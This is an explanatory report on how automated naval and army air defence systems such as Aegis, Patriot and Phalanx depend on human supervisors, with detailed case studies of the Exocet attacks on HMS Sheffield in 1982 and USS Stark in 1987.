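# Reliability of automated air defence when human supervisors are absent or overloaded

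## How automated air defence works and what its human supervisors do

Automated air defence systems use radars, computers and weapons that can find an approaching aircraft or missile, sort it as friend or threat and shoot at it within seconds, with little or no human action. Warships carry these systems, and armies place them around airfields, cities and troops. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, cite an estimate that at least 89 militaries operate air defence systems. They attribute the automation to shrinking reaction times. Supersonic aircraft left gunners less time to aim, and in 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying Soviet missiles. The US Navy then developed an automatic gun to shoot down such missiles at the last moment.

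These weapons still have a human supervisor, who may be one person or a team, and who can enable the weapon, approve its fire or stop it from firing. Commanders often also rely on the supervisor to catch what the automation gets wrong or fails to do. The defence's reliability therefore depends partly on what happens when the supervisor is absent, busy or badly informed. The defence may fail to fire at a real threat, or it may fire at a civilian aircraft or its own side (friendly fire).

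Much of the public evidence concerns three American systems. Aegis, the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, first went to sea in USS Ticonderoga in 1983. Patriot is an army missile battery from the early 1980s that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Phalanx, which the Navy first installed in 1980, is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, used as a last defence at close range. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists all three among weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. People set most of those conditions in advance, some of them years before the weapon is fired.

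### One engagement, step by step

To stop a missile flying low over the sea towards it, a destroyer with both Aegis and a Phalanx goes through seven steps: detection, tracking, identification, threat evaluation, weapon assignment, firing and assessment. A Patriot battery goes through the same steps on land.

The main Aegis radar searches, tracks and guides missiles at the same time, and it can follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The Phalanx has its own search radar and can work without the ship's. A Patriot radar covers only a sector of the sky, so its crew must point it the right way. Before anything appears, people also decide where to station the ship or battery and how to configure the radar for the weather and the coast. These choices matter because reflections from land, waves and rain can shorten detection range and break up the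 record of a target's movement, according to a passage reproduced by CIMSEC, a forum on naval affairs.

That record, called the track, is the system's running file on one detected object, with its position, speed and assigned identity. In Aegis, a computer named Command and Decision merges data from several sensors into one track file (Watermolen, 2025, *The shield of the fleet*). The Phalanx uses a second, narrow-beam antenna to follow a target that its search antenna has found. Every later step uses the track, so an error in it carries through to those steps.

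The system measures an object's position and speed but has to infer its identity from several clues. One is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, and airliners do not carry military codes. Bode and Watts describe a further check, in which the system compares the object's path and speed with engagement zones that people have drawn up from civil air routes and friendly flight plans. The operators also consult their rules of engagement, the orders that set out when they may fire. By common accounts, the Phalanx makes no IFF query of its own and uses only its radar data.

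Other units can also supply a track's identity. Ships, aircraft and batteries share tracks over data links, which are radio networks such as Link 16, used by American and allied forces. A destroyer may receive a track labelled "hostile" from an aircraft whose crew watched the launch, but the labels it receives may also be wrong. Cooperative Engagement Capability, which the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, lists among the equipment of Aegis ships, shares the radar measurements themselves, so a ship can work on a target its own radar is not tracking.

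The settings that crews choose in advance mainly affect threat evaluation. Aegis crews write "doctrine statements", which *Fire Control Systems*, part of a Navy training manual, describes as defining automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. A statement might cover any unidentified object that is closing on the ship below a given height and above a given speed. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how the statements are prepared, drawing on Captain Galluch, a former commander of the destroyer USS Ramage. A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors begins drafting them months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. On arrival, the crew disables the weapons and tests the statements against real traffic in the region to see whether ordinary traffic would trigger them.

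Patriot crews in 2003 had far less say over their system's rules than Aegis officers do. They chose among a handful of modes whose rules the designers had written years earlier. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that once a military fields a weapon, the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed. That describes the 2003 Patriot fairly well, but not Aegis, because each ship's officers can rewrite a good part of those conditions for each deployment. The Phalanx is more like Patriot. Its program tests whether an object is approaching, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between two limits, which the operator can adjust within a fixed range.

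The next step is choosing a weapon. On Aegis ships, the captain's doctrine determines how much of the engagement the operators control. They may select the weapon while the computer calculates the timing and point of interception, as Watermolen describes, or the system may carry out the "fully automatic reaction" described in the training manual. When several targets arrive together, the computer ranks them by preset priorities. On ships without Aegis, the Ship Self-Defense System can recommend a response or carry one out, and the response need not be a missile. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, from another Navy training manual, mentions jamming, decoys and chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that draws a radar-guided missile away.

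Scharre watched a crew in a shore simulator use each of the four Aegis settings. In manual, where sailors do every step, the missile launched well under a minute after the crew began work on the track. Semi-Auto, in which the computer prepares part of the shot, cut the time by more than half. Auto SM automates more of the preparation, but a person must still act before the missile launches. Under Auto-Special, the computer fires at any track that meets the doctrine's conditions, and it did so within a few seconds. A captain can use different settings for different threats, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning. The sailors knew that a track was coming, so their times are close to the best a crew could do, and a tired watch at night would be slower.

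The last step is to establish whether the target is still coming. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes the Phalanx as the only deployed close-in weapon that performs every function from search to kill assessment by itself. The Phalanx also has to stop firing promptly, because its magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of fire at 4,500 rounds a minute. An Aegis crew can abort a missile after launch, which is not possible with rounds from a gun. In the simulator, Galluch ordered an abort after an Auto-Special launch, and the missile destroyed itself in flight.

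### Consent, veto and standby

The main practical difference between the many settings is what the weapon does if nobody intervenes. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence, reproduces a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. For a weapon, level 5 is a consent mode, in which the computer suggests firing but does so only if the operator approves. Level 6 is a veto mode, in which the computer fires unless the operator stops it within a limited time.

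A weapon in standby has power, or is warming up, but it will not engage until someone changes its mode. The supervisor has to notice the danger, decide that it warrants changing the mode, change it, and wait for the weapon to find the target. The supervisor may have to do this without a prompt, because the weapon's own search may not be running, whereas in consent mode the system has already done the preparatory work and can prompt the supervisor with a recommendation.

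The table applies the distinction to the three systems, as described by Scharre (Aegis), Hawley and colleagues (Patriot) and the Navy manual (Phalanx).

| Setting | What has to happen before a shot | If nobody is at the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis manual, Semi-Auto or Auto SM | A person takes the firing action | No fire |
| Aegis Auto-Special | The track meets the doctrine's conditions and the firing key is at green | Fire |
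| Patriot semi-automatic | A person orders the engagement | No fire |
| Patriot automatic | The track meets the preset rules | Fire |
| Phalanx manual | The panel shows "recommend fire" and a person fires | No fire |
| Phalanx automatic | The target meets the program's criteria | Fire |
| Any weapon in standby | Someone changes the mode | No fire |

A supervisor's absence therefore has opposite effects in the two modes. In consent mode, a real missile gets through even if the radar has tracked it perfectly, while a friendly aircraft that the computer has misidentified is unharmed. In veto mode, the weapon engages the missile as designed, but also the friendly aircraft. Absence is easy to get used to because it does no harm in consent mode as long as no attack comes, or in veto mode as long as the automation is right.

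The firing key listed in the table for Aegis operates the Fire Inhibit Switch, a hardware cutout that keeps all voltage from the weapons until an officer turns the key to green. In Scharre's demonstration, the tactical action officer, who runs the fight on the captain's behalf, kept the key at red until the moment of each shot, even with Auto-Special active, and turned it back as soon as the missile had gone. While the key is at red, the switch keeps the ship in consent mode even though Auto-Special puts the software in veto mode, so nothing fires if the officer leaves.

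Official descriptions can obscure what the human supervisor approves. Bode and Watts quote a British parliamentary answer of 2014 in which Lord Astor of Hever described the Phalanx as a weapon whose release a human must authorise. The Navy manual describes an automatic mode in which the gun engages on its own. Both descriptions can be true if authorising release means switching the gun to automatic, but a person who does that approves a category of targets and may do so hours before any particular target appears. The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not resolve the ambiguity, because sources use them differently. Scharre counts a system that needs approval for each shot as having a human in the loop, while Bode and Watts describe the human in the same arrangement as on the loop if the computer has picked the target.

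They do so because, they argue, an operator working at machine speed can only react to what the computer proposes, so the need for approval becomes in practice a time-limited veto. This is a persuasive description of a hurried person's judgement, but it does not apply when the person is absent. The two modes then have opposite results, because a system that needs approval waits and one that can only be vetoed fires.

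Commanders accept veto mode because they may face many missiles at once. Galluch told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, and that manual control works well against one or two threats. Against a mass of missiles, he would press a single button to activate a package of doctrine statements built and tested beforehand, with a crew still at the consoles. In the U.S. Army's interview *Critical thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre contrasts this supervised defence with a hypothetical Aegis ship in full Auto-Special, pointed at enemy territory, with everybody gone ashore. He considers the risks vastly different. Negotiators on rules for autonomous weapons argue over much the same distinction.

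### Four conditions of the supervisor

When the supervisor is away from the post, the system's mode alone determines the outcome. A fully staffed operations room, the compartment from which officers fight the ship (the US Navy calls it the combat information center), may also lack anyone with the authority to change the relevant setting. This can happen because only the captain may activate Aegis doctrine, unless written orders delegate that power to the tactical action officer on watch.

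A distracted supervisor is present but not paying attention to the right display. The cause can be another task or having nothing to do. Hawley and colleagues cite vigilance research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Psychologists call the decline in detection of rare signals over time the vigilance decrement. Designers often try to counter it by making operators keep a log, but people can fill in a log without taking in what they write. Air defence is prone to the problem because real attacks are rare. Hawley told Scharre that Patriot crews on deployment were, in effect, only monitoring their scopes.

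An overloaded supervisor is paying attention but has more to deal with than one person can handle. Galluch gives the example of a watch of ten or twelve people who are controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats with guns when cruise missiles arrive from several directions. "You can miss things coming in," he said. An alarm that would rouse a distracted operator may make overload worse by adding another demand. Giving the supervisor less to do helps, which is the argument for handing part of the work to the computer.

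Supervisors find it harder to notice when they are misinformed. A misinformed supervisor is present, alert and has time, but has a false picture of the situation, perhaps because a track carries the wrong identity or a colleague has misread a display. In consent mode, they may approve an attack on a friend or withhold approval against a real missile. In veto mode, they may stop a correct engagement or let a wrong one run. Automation bias, which means accepting an automated recommendation without adequate checking, adds to the danger, since Hawley and colleagues note that relying on automated decisions can make operators less attentive to contrary information. Bode and Watts argue that a supervisor needs a working knowledge of how the system classifies tracks and an understanding of the situation outside, and they found that operators do not always have either.

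A human supervisor is less likely to catch an error when the person and the computer rely on the same track, because if the track is wrong, both are likely to be wrong. Engineers call this a dependent failure, in which two safeguards fail through a shared cause. Adding staff at the same screens would do little to prevent it, but a second source of information might help, such as a radio call to the aircraft or a report from another ship.

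One of the four conditions can also lead to another. An overloaded officer who misses a change in an aircraft's altitude is then misinformed, and an officer who steps out for ten minutes returns to an air picture that has changed.

### The time budget

How much any of this matters depends on the seconds available. Against a low-flying missile, geometry sets the limit. Radar waves travel nearly straight while the earth's surface curves away beneath them, so a missile close to the water stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. The distance from an antenna at height h to its horizon is √(2Rh), where R is the radius of the earth. Engineers usually enlarge R by a third, because air under normal conditions bends radio waves slightly downwards. With the height in metres and the distance in kilometres the expression becomes 4.12√h. The missile has a horizon of its own, and the two add up:

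radar horizon in km = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)

For an antenna 20 metres above the sea and a missile flying at 4 metres, the square roots of the heights are 4.47 and 2, which puts the horizon about 27 kilometres away. The table shows how long the missile takes to cover that distance at 300 metres a second, just under the speed of sound, and at 900 metres a second. It also shows the times when the radar is on an aircraft flying over the ship at 9,000 metres.

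| Height of radar | Horizon for a missile at 4 m | Time at 300 m/s | Time at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m (ship's mast) | 27 km | 89 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 9,000 m (aircraft) | about 400 km | 22 minutes | 7 minutes |

Doubling the mast's height from 20 to 40 metres adds only a little range, less than 8 kilometres, or 25 seconds against the slower missile. Early warning, meaning notice of a threat from a sensor outside the defended ship or battery, adds much more time. A ship may also detect the aircraft that launches the missile, if it flies high enough. An aircraft at 1,000 metres comes over the horizon of a ship with a 20-metre mast about 149 kilometres out, minutes before any missile does. The horizon matters much less for a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile, because the missile comes down from a great height. The crew's time depends on the radar's range and the missile's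 speed.

The 89 and 30 seconds are times to impact, and the crew cannot use all of that time. A radar needs more than one detection to form a track, and clutter can delay the first. The defending missile then takes time to reach the threat. Suppose that it averages 900 metres a second and that the ship launches it 30 seconds after the threat crosses the horizon. The slower threat is then nearly 18 kilometres away, and the two meet about 13 kilometres from the ship, which leaves time for another shot. The faster threat has already hit the ship by then. A launch after 10 seconds would meet it at about 9 kilometres, and one after 20 seconds at little more than 4. In consent mode, a supervisor who needs half a minute to understand and approve a prompt is therefore quick enough to stop the slower missile but not the faster one.

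A close-in weapon leaves almost no time for a person to act. The Phalanx opens fire at roughly 2 kilometres, a distance a missile covers in under 7 seconds at 300 metres a second and in little more than 2 seconds at 900. In manual mode, the "recommend fire" signal, the operator's reaction and the burst must all fit into that time. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article from the Navy centre that tests the gun, describes it as built to respond automatically, faster than a human can react. A person has only the same few seconds to veto a mistaken burst before it starts, unless the mistake was visible earlier on another display.

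The aircraft's 400-kilometre figure needs even more caution. It is the distance at which an approaching missile comes over the horizon, but a small missile against a background of waves may not show up on the radar until it is much closer. Unusual layers of air can also bend the radar beam and move the horizon. Once the aircraft has a track, its crew must recognise it as a threat and send it to the ship by data link or voice. Someone on the ship must then match the message to the right object and act on it, which includes switching on the Phalanx if it is in standby.

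## HMS Sheffield, 1982: officers away from their posts

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, an Exocet missile from an Argentine aircraft hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield. The crew of another destroyer had detected the attackers about six minutes earlier and warned the rest of the force, but nobody aboard Sheffield fired at the missile or tried to decoy it. Twenty people died and 26 were injured, according to the Royal Navy's *HMS Medway hosts Falklands veteran for HMS Sheffield remembrance service* (2026). The ship sank under tow six days later.

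Nearly every defensive action on Sheffield needed a person to start it. The main air-defence weapon was Sea Dart, a long-range missile that the crew could fire only after locking the Type 909 tracking radar on to the target. The ship also had a 4.5-inch gun, 20-millimetre guns and chaff rockets. The computer could follow some tracks automatically, but it could not engage targets by itself. No ship in the British task force had a modern close-in weapon such as the Phalanx, as the defence analyst Beedall pointed out in the UK Defence Journal in 2018. When a supervisor was absent, therefore, the weapons did not fire, as in consent mode, and often there was no prompt to fire either.

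Most of what the public knows comes from a naval Board of Inquiry that sat in June 1982. The Ministry of Defence kept its report secret until 2006, when it released a redacted version without the witness statements (the minister's announcement is in MercoPress, *Findings into the loss of HMS Sheffield become public*, 2006). It declassified the full report in 2017. The file is open to visitors but not digitised, according to The National Archives' catalogue entry for *Operation Corporate (Falkland Conflict)*, so many later accounts rely on the extracts in Cobain's *Revealed* (Guardian, 2017).

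### The last thirteen minutes

An Argentine patrol aircraft found Sheffield just after 07:50 local time and kept track of its position. Two Super Étendard jets, each carrying one Exocet missile, took off at 09:45 and refuelled in the air, according to Key Military's *HMS Sheffield Tragedy*. They then flew just above the waves towards the British force, so the ships' long-range radars could hardly detect them.

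Sheffield and two destroyers of the same class, Glasgow and Coventry, formed the outer line of defence. The Royal Naval Association's *4 May* places the three ships almost 20 miles west of the frigates. Sheffield had just taken over the south-western position from Coventry, whose tracking radar needed repair. Commanders judged Coventry's new station in the north-west less threatened, according to *Our War*, a history on the HMS Coventry D118 website.

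British and Argentine accounts use different clocks, so the table shows how long before impact each event happened. The 13- and 6-minute figures come from a minister's written answer in Hansard (2000).

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 13 minutes | Operators on the carrier HMS Invincible, which coordinated air defence, detect a contact about 180 miles away and judge it spurious |
| About 6 minutes | Glasgow's crew detect the jets' radar, warn the force and go to action stations |
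| After the warning | In Sheffield's operations room, the principal warfare officer learns of the report, and a broadcast calls back the anti-air warfare officer |
| 1 to 3 minutes | The jets launch both missiles and turn for home |
| Last seconds | Officers on Sheffield's bridge see the attack coming but broadcast no warning |
| Impact | One Exocet hits the starboard side; the other misses and later falls into the sea near the frigate Yarmouth |

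The launch time is uncertain. Naval Gazing (2018) puts it a minute before impact. Other accounts say the jets fired from 20 to 30 miles away, which would give a missile travelling at 300 metres a second a flight time of roughly two to three minutes. Either way, at least about half of the six minutes or more had passed before any missile was in the air. Glasgow's warning was about the aircraft, and it gave Sheffield far more time than the ship would have had from the moment the missile came over Sheffield's horizon.

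### Who was away and who was there

The anti-air warfare officer, Nick Batho, was responsible for defending the ship against aircraft and missiles. He was in the officers' mess when the call came, and his assistant had gone to the toilet. Cobain reported that the Board found Batho negligent because his "lengthy absence" had left an important air-defence position unmanned.

The principal warfare officer was in the operations room throughout, but the Board found him negligent too, for not reacting as doctrine and training required. He failed "partly through inexperience, but more importantly from inadequacy", according to the report, which Cobain quotes. British doctrine called for a ship that suspected a missile attack to turn towards the threat, speed up and fire chaff. He could have begun all of that without Batho. The officers on the bridge were also at their posts, but the Board described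 them as "mesmerised" by what they saw.

The captain, a submariner, and his second-in-command, a helicopter officer, were also absent from the operations room. Batho later said that the two would normally take alternate watches there at this state of readiness, but did not on Sheffield because they knew too little about air defence. If he is right, the room had been short of a senior officer for days before he left it.

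Batho's return did little to restore supervision. He came back believing that the danger was from bombs and that Exocets were not a threat that day, and at most a minute or two remained.

### How a satellite transmission hid the attackers

Sheffield should have been able to detect the jets itself. Like Glasgow, it carried a receiver that picked up signals from other radars. To aim their missiles, the Argentine pilots had to climb briefly and switch on their Agave radar, whose signals could be detected by any ship monitoring for them.

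At that moment Sheffield was transmitting through its satellite terminal, known as SCOT. A contributor to *HMS Sheffield -Declassified Report*, a 2017 thread on a forum for pilots, explains the problem. The terminal and the Agave radar used the same frequency band. The terminal aimed its main beam at a satellite, but some power leaked out sideways, and from a few metres away even that leakage swamped the faint signal of a distant radar. The contributor adds that the navy never fitted Sheffield with filters that would have reduced the interference. The thread is a weak source, but its main point agrees with the Board's finding as Cobain reports it, and with Batho's account. (Cobain calls the blinded equipment a radar. It was a receiver.)

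The Royal Naval Association treats the transmission as an accident of timing, while Batho described it as a calculated risk. After days without an attack, he allowed the terminal to operate so that the ship could handle its signal traffic, and he expected the principal warfare officer to silence it as soon as anyone reported an Agave radar. The use of the ship's best sensor therefore depended on one officer, who had to take Glasgow's warning seriously enough to silence the terminal before he could check it.

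Batho believed the officer did give the order, because the receiver picked up the Exocet's radar just after impact. But the order came too late for the receiver to give useful warning.

### What earlier false alarms did to the warning

Batho recalled that in the days before this warning the crew had heard numerous reports of "Condor", the British code name for the Agave radar, and that each turned out to be a friendly Sea Harrier. The minister's answer in Hansard mentions frequent spurious radar contacts across the force over the same period, which is why Invincible's team dismissed the contacts it detected.

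Some loss of trust in warnings is reasonable after repeated false alarms. Suppose there had been ten warnings, all false (the true number is not public). Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next warning is real, or 1/(n + 2) after n false warnings. The rule assumes that nothing else distinguishes one warning from another.

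Whether a 1-in-12 chance justifies a response depends on the resources and effort the response requires. Sheffield had 48 chaff rockets, enough for three patterns of 16. Firing at every warning would have emptied the launchers long before a real attack. Batho said he held back because of this shortage and because he believed any attack would come with bombs. But calling the captain, silencing the satellite terminal or sending the gun crews to their weapons would have taken very little effort. The false alarms help to explain why nobody fired chaff, but they explain much less well why nobody took these other steps.

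By Batho's account, when he sat down after returning from the wardroom, he asked the fighter controller whether any friendly aircraft were patrolling on the reported bearing. None were, which removed the usual innocent explanation and should have made Glasgow's warning much more credible. Anyone in the room could have made this quick check as soon as the warning arrived.

### Glasgow and Sheffield compared

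Glasgow was in the same line as Sheffield and was a ship of the same class, with the same main weapons. Its crew had dealt with the same days of false contacts, but they went to action stations and fired chaff. HMS Coventry D118 records that Coventry's crew also picked up signs of the attack on their receiver and fired chaff. A fast response was therefore possible with this equipment and this many false alarms.

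The comparison with Glasgow has limits. Glasgow's crew had detected the radar themselves, and by some accounts they matched it to a contact on their own search radar. Sheffield's officers had only a report from another ship, because their own receiver could not detect it. Some accounts claim that the warning never reached Sheffield, but according to Batho's statement, the principal warfare officer told him of another ship's Condor report as he came in. No data seems to have arrived over the data link, however. Glasgow's response showed that a crew could react in time, but not that the reaction would have stopped an Exocet, because neither missile hit Glasgow and there is no good evidence that either was heading for it.

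### The Board's words, the newspapers' words and Batho's reply

The best-known description of the failure is a list that begins "Nobody called the captain" and goes on to the missing chaff, the unmanned weapons and the lack of any attempt to shoot down the missiles. Beedall prints it as a quotation from the Board's report. Cobain's article of the year before has nearly the same words outside quotation marks, as his own summary. The summary may be accurate, but it is not reliable evidence of the Board's wording. Cobain also uses his own words, not a quotation, when he says that Batho was drinking coffee.

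Batho disputes parts of the wording. He published a statement in 2006, which STRASAM's *The Attack on HMS Sheffield in the Falklands War* retells in the first person, with a warning that his memory may have faded. He said he had left the operations room to check the height of the cloud base, because an inexperienced officer on the bridge had given him a figure very different from his own earlier observation. He expected bombers whose pilots needed to see the ship, so he believed low cloud would protect it. On the way back he stopped at his cabin to look up Argentine bomb-aiming equipment in a secret file. He then passed through the wardroom, where he talked to some of the crew for a few minutes. He said someone may have offered him coffee, but that he had not gone there for it.

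This account helps explain the officer's absence but does not change how long he was away. It also conflicts with the ministry's 2001 statement, reported by Cobain, that he was not required in the operations room at the time. Batho wrote that the officer was on watch and called his departure a serious error of judgement.

The Board and Batho disagree about the intelligence. The Board concluded that Batho had misread an assessment, part of a "sizeable and daunting bundle" of paper, and thought the Super Étendards were out of range. Some of the crew did not know that the jets could refuel in the air. Batho says the intelligence itself was wrong, because it stated that Argentina had not yet fitted its air-launched Exocets to the jets. Both accounts may be partly true, and either error would have led him to look for bombers.

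The accounts also conflict on two points about the minutes around the impact. According to Cobain's summary, nobody tried to shoot down the missiles, but Batho remembered the Sea Dart team trying and failing to lock on. The Board listed the slow response of the tracking radar and its operator among the causes of the loss, which fits Batho's memory better than it fits the summary. The Board also recorded that Batho was still insisting twelve minutes after the hit that no missile had struck. Batho recalled that the electronic warfare team identified an Exocet at once and that everyone then knew. The Board's version deserves more weight on this point because the Board took evidence within weeks, while Batho was writing 24 years later.

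The navy punished nobody. Admiral Fieldhouse, the commander-in-chief, accepted that both officers appeared to have been negligent but decided against courts martial. A minister told Parliament that reopening the case would serve no purpose (Hansard, 2001).

### Could anyone have stopped the missile?

Beedall quotes the Board as saying that if the crew had reacted correctly and quickly, "it might have been possible to frustrate the attack". Batho replied that the outcome might have been the same had he stayed, which is compatible with the Board's view.

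The forum contributor argues that the crew had almost no chance once the missile was in sight. If the bridge officers saw it a nautical mile away, which is his guess, they had about five and a half seconds. Chaff takes time to spread, and a late call to action stations would have sent people running through open watertight doors as the missile hit. He also doubts that any weapon on board could have shot it down. These are fair objections to blaming the bridge, but they apply less to the finding on the operations room, which had minutes to respond. Crews who fired chaff early enough later in the war apparently did deflect some Exocets, although a decoyed missile can find another target, as when missiles meant for the carrier Hermes hit the merchant ship Atlantic Conveyor. Early chaff was probably Sheffield's best chance, but nobody can quantify that chance.

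It is harder still to judge what an automatic gun would have done. Somebody would have had to switch it to automatic, and officers who expected bombers might have left it in standby. The American frigate Stark had a Phalanx gun when it was attacked five years later, but the gun never fired. The loss of Sheffield shows the harm that absence and inaction can do on a ship that depends on people for almost everything, but it doesn't test the reliability of automation, because the ship had no automatic defence.

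### What the Royal Navy changed

Commanders made the first change within days, pairing each remaining destroyer of the class with a frigate carrying Sea Wolf, a short-range missile with automatic tracking. On 12 May Argentine jets attacked Glasgow and its partner, Brilliant. Glasgow's Sea Dart and gun both failed, but Brilliant's Sea Wolf shot down two aircraft, and a third crashed while avoiding the debris. When a second wave came, Sea Wolf also failed, and a bomb passed through Glasgow without exploding. An anonymous reader commenting under Beedall's article attributes the Sea Wolf failure to trackers that lost their lock and reset when a target turned away. The reader says an operator steered the tracker using a television picture until a software patch arrived. If that is right, a person made up for a fault in the automation, but only because they were at the controls and already knew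 about it.

After the war the navy installed new light guns and point-defence weapons across the fleet, made damage-control training more realistic and replaced synthetic uniforms that had melted on to sailors' skin. HMS Glasgow eventually received two Phalanx guns. Beedall's examples cover weapons, clothing, ship design and firefighting, but not who must be in the operations room or who may leave it.

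## USS Stark, 1987: an automatic gun in standby

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 of the crew. The crew had known about the aircraft for more than an hour but fired no weapon or decoy. The ship had a modern close-in gun, the Phalanx, but it stayed in standby throughout.

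Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's formal investigation and finished it within four weeks. The Department of the Navy (2018) has published a redacted copy, which includes his almost minute-by-minute findings of fact but not his opinions. The other official inquiry is the House Armed Services Committee's *Report on the staff investigation into the Iraqi attack* (1987). Sharp's is more reliable, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's analysis of the attack, because he cross-examined all the participants, while the House staff interviewed only enlisted sailors.

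### From the first warning to the hits

An AWACS, an American radar aircraft monitoring air traffic over the Gulf, first reported the Iraqi aircraft at about 20:00, roughly 200 nautical miles from Stark. The destroyer Coontz relayed the Iraqi aircraft's track to the frigate by data link. The table combines Sharp's findings with the Naval Institute's account of that first report and its figure for the distance at which the first missile was launched.

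| Local time | Minutes before first hit | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | 69 | The AWACS crew warn Stark of an Iraqi aircraft |
| 20:15 | 54 | The captain visits the operations room and tells the officer in charge to watch the track closely |
| 20:50 | 19 | The Phalanx operator leaves for the toilet |
| 20:55 | 14 | The captain, on the bridge, asks why Stark's own radar does not show the aircraft; a sailor changes the radar's range setting |
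| 20:57 | 12 | The captain goes to his cabin |
| 21:01 | 8 | Stark's crew start to track the aircraft continuously on their own radar |
| 21:03 | 6 | With the aircraft 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asks to radio a warning; the officer in charge says, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | 4 | The aircraft turns towards Stark at 32.5 nautical miles, and nobody notices |
| 21:07 | 2 | The pilot fires the first Exocet at 22.5 nautical miles; the officer in charge sees the turn and has someone call the captain |
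| 21:08 | 1 | The pilot fires the second Exocet; Stark's crew make two radio challenges, and a sailor goes to arm the chaff launchers |
| 21:09 | 0 | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

Sharp's team had to reconcile several clocks and moved some radio times by a minute, so the shorter intervals could be wrong by about that much. Other accounts differ by more. The Los Angeles Times (1987) timed the attack at 21:12. A Pentagon narrative from a joint inquiry in Baghdad, summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (1987), puts everything about an hour later, which suggests a different time zone rather than a different order of events.

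Early Pentagon statements also said that the pilot fired from 11 or 12 nautical miles, where the aircraft was when Stark's crew challenged it. The longer distance in the table fits the other evidence better. Fandom's *USS Stark (FFG-31)*, a wiki page, puts the second launch at 15.5 nautical miles. At 300 metres a second, missiles fired from 22.5 and 15.5 nautical miles would fly for 139 and 96 seconds. According to the Pentagon narrative, the pilot fired them 70 seconds apart, so they should have arrived about 27 seconds apart, which matches Sharp's finding. A launch from 12 nautical miles would have left the crew only 74 seconds to respond.

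The type of aircraft is also disputed. Sharp identified a Mirage F-1 fighter, while The National Interest's *USS Stark* describes a business jet that the Americans took for a Mirage. MiGFlug's *Nobody Agrees What Attacked the Stark*, a company blog post, covers the disagreement. One reason for doubt is that Sharp had to ask specialists whether a Mirage could carry two Exocets. His version is still the official one, although the American team in Baghdad never interviewed the pilot. The crew's task was the same either way, because they believed they were tracking an Iraqi Mirage and knew it could carry Exocets.

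### Who was in the operations room

About a third of the crew were at battle stations, which was normal for this kind of patrol. Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the tactical action officer, was in charge of the operations room. An ensign was both the room's watch officer and the weapons control officer. Nobody was working at the weapons control console until 21:07. When Moncrief sent the ensign there, he found the executive officer, the ship's second-in-command, in the chair and had to ask him to get up.

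The executive officer had come in at about 21:04 to discuss an administrative matter. He saw that Moncrief was busy, so he waited and watched. He had written authority to direct or replace Moncrief in an emergency, but Sharp found that the executive officer did nothing to inform himself about the situation and therefore saw nothing wrong with the response.

The Phalanx operator, who also ran a fire-control console, left for the toilet with a senior technician's permission but did not tell Moncrief or the ensign. Fourteen minutes later the technician sent a sailor to find him. The operator's post was still vacant when the missiles arrived.

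Captain Glenn Brindel was in his cabin from about 20:57. The ensign rang him there at 21:07, got no answer, and then tried the bridge. Three days after the attack, Brindel told reporters that he had been in the ship's command center (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). Sharp's findings contradict him, and a witness saw him come out of his cabin after the first hit. Officers were away from their posts, as on HMS Sheffield, but Stark's main air-defence supervisor was in the command center and knew about the aircraft.

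The captain and the watch also had different ideas of how ready the ship was. Brindel believed he had set Condition III Yellow. Moncrief, the ensign and the senior radar operator all believed it was III White, a lower state of readiness. The Naval Institute gives this as the reason the ensign had not started his console. Brindel therefore went to his cabin believing the weapons were closer to use than they were.

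### The state of each defence

| Defence | When the pilot fired the first missile | When it hit |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | In standby, operator away | In standby |
| Chaff launchers | Not armed | Armed seconds earlier, not fired |
| Main fire-control radar | Searching | Locked on to the aircraft, not the missile |
| Second fire-control radar | In standby | In standby |
| Standard missiles and 76 mm gun | No target assigned | Not fired |
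| Radar-warning receiver | Working, with its missile alarm switched off | The same |
| Automatic tracking for the air-search radar | Out of order | The same |

Accounts differ on which mode the Phalanx was in. Brindel said that the gun was in manual and that the crew were switching it to automatic when the first missile hit. Sharp found that it was in standby during the entire attack, and that neither Moncrief nor the senior technician switched it even to manual. The Naval Institute's analysis describes the gun as turned off in one passage and as put into standby at about 21:08 in another.

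Sharp's finding would also explain why nobody heard the Phalanx sound an alarm as the missiles approached. Officials could not explain this in the first days of the inquiry, when they told reporters that a Phalanx in manual should have sounded one (*Los Angeles Times*, "Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning"). A gun in standby probably would not have done so. However, the Naval Institute claims that the Phalanx began to search even in standby, although the Institute found no indication that the gun detected the missiles.

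The radar-warning receiver should also have alerted the crew, since an Exocet uses its own radar to find a ship. Its main operator had turned off the audible alarm for incoming missiles because he thought it went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals. Neither of the two operators saw a missile warning on the screen. They may have missed it, or the receiver's library of known radars may have been out of date, a problem the Navy has admitted.

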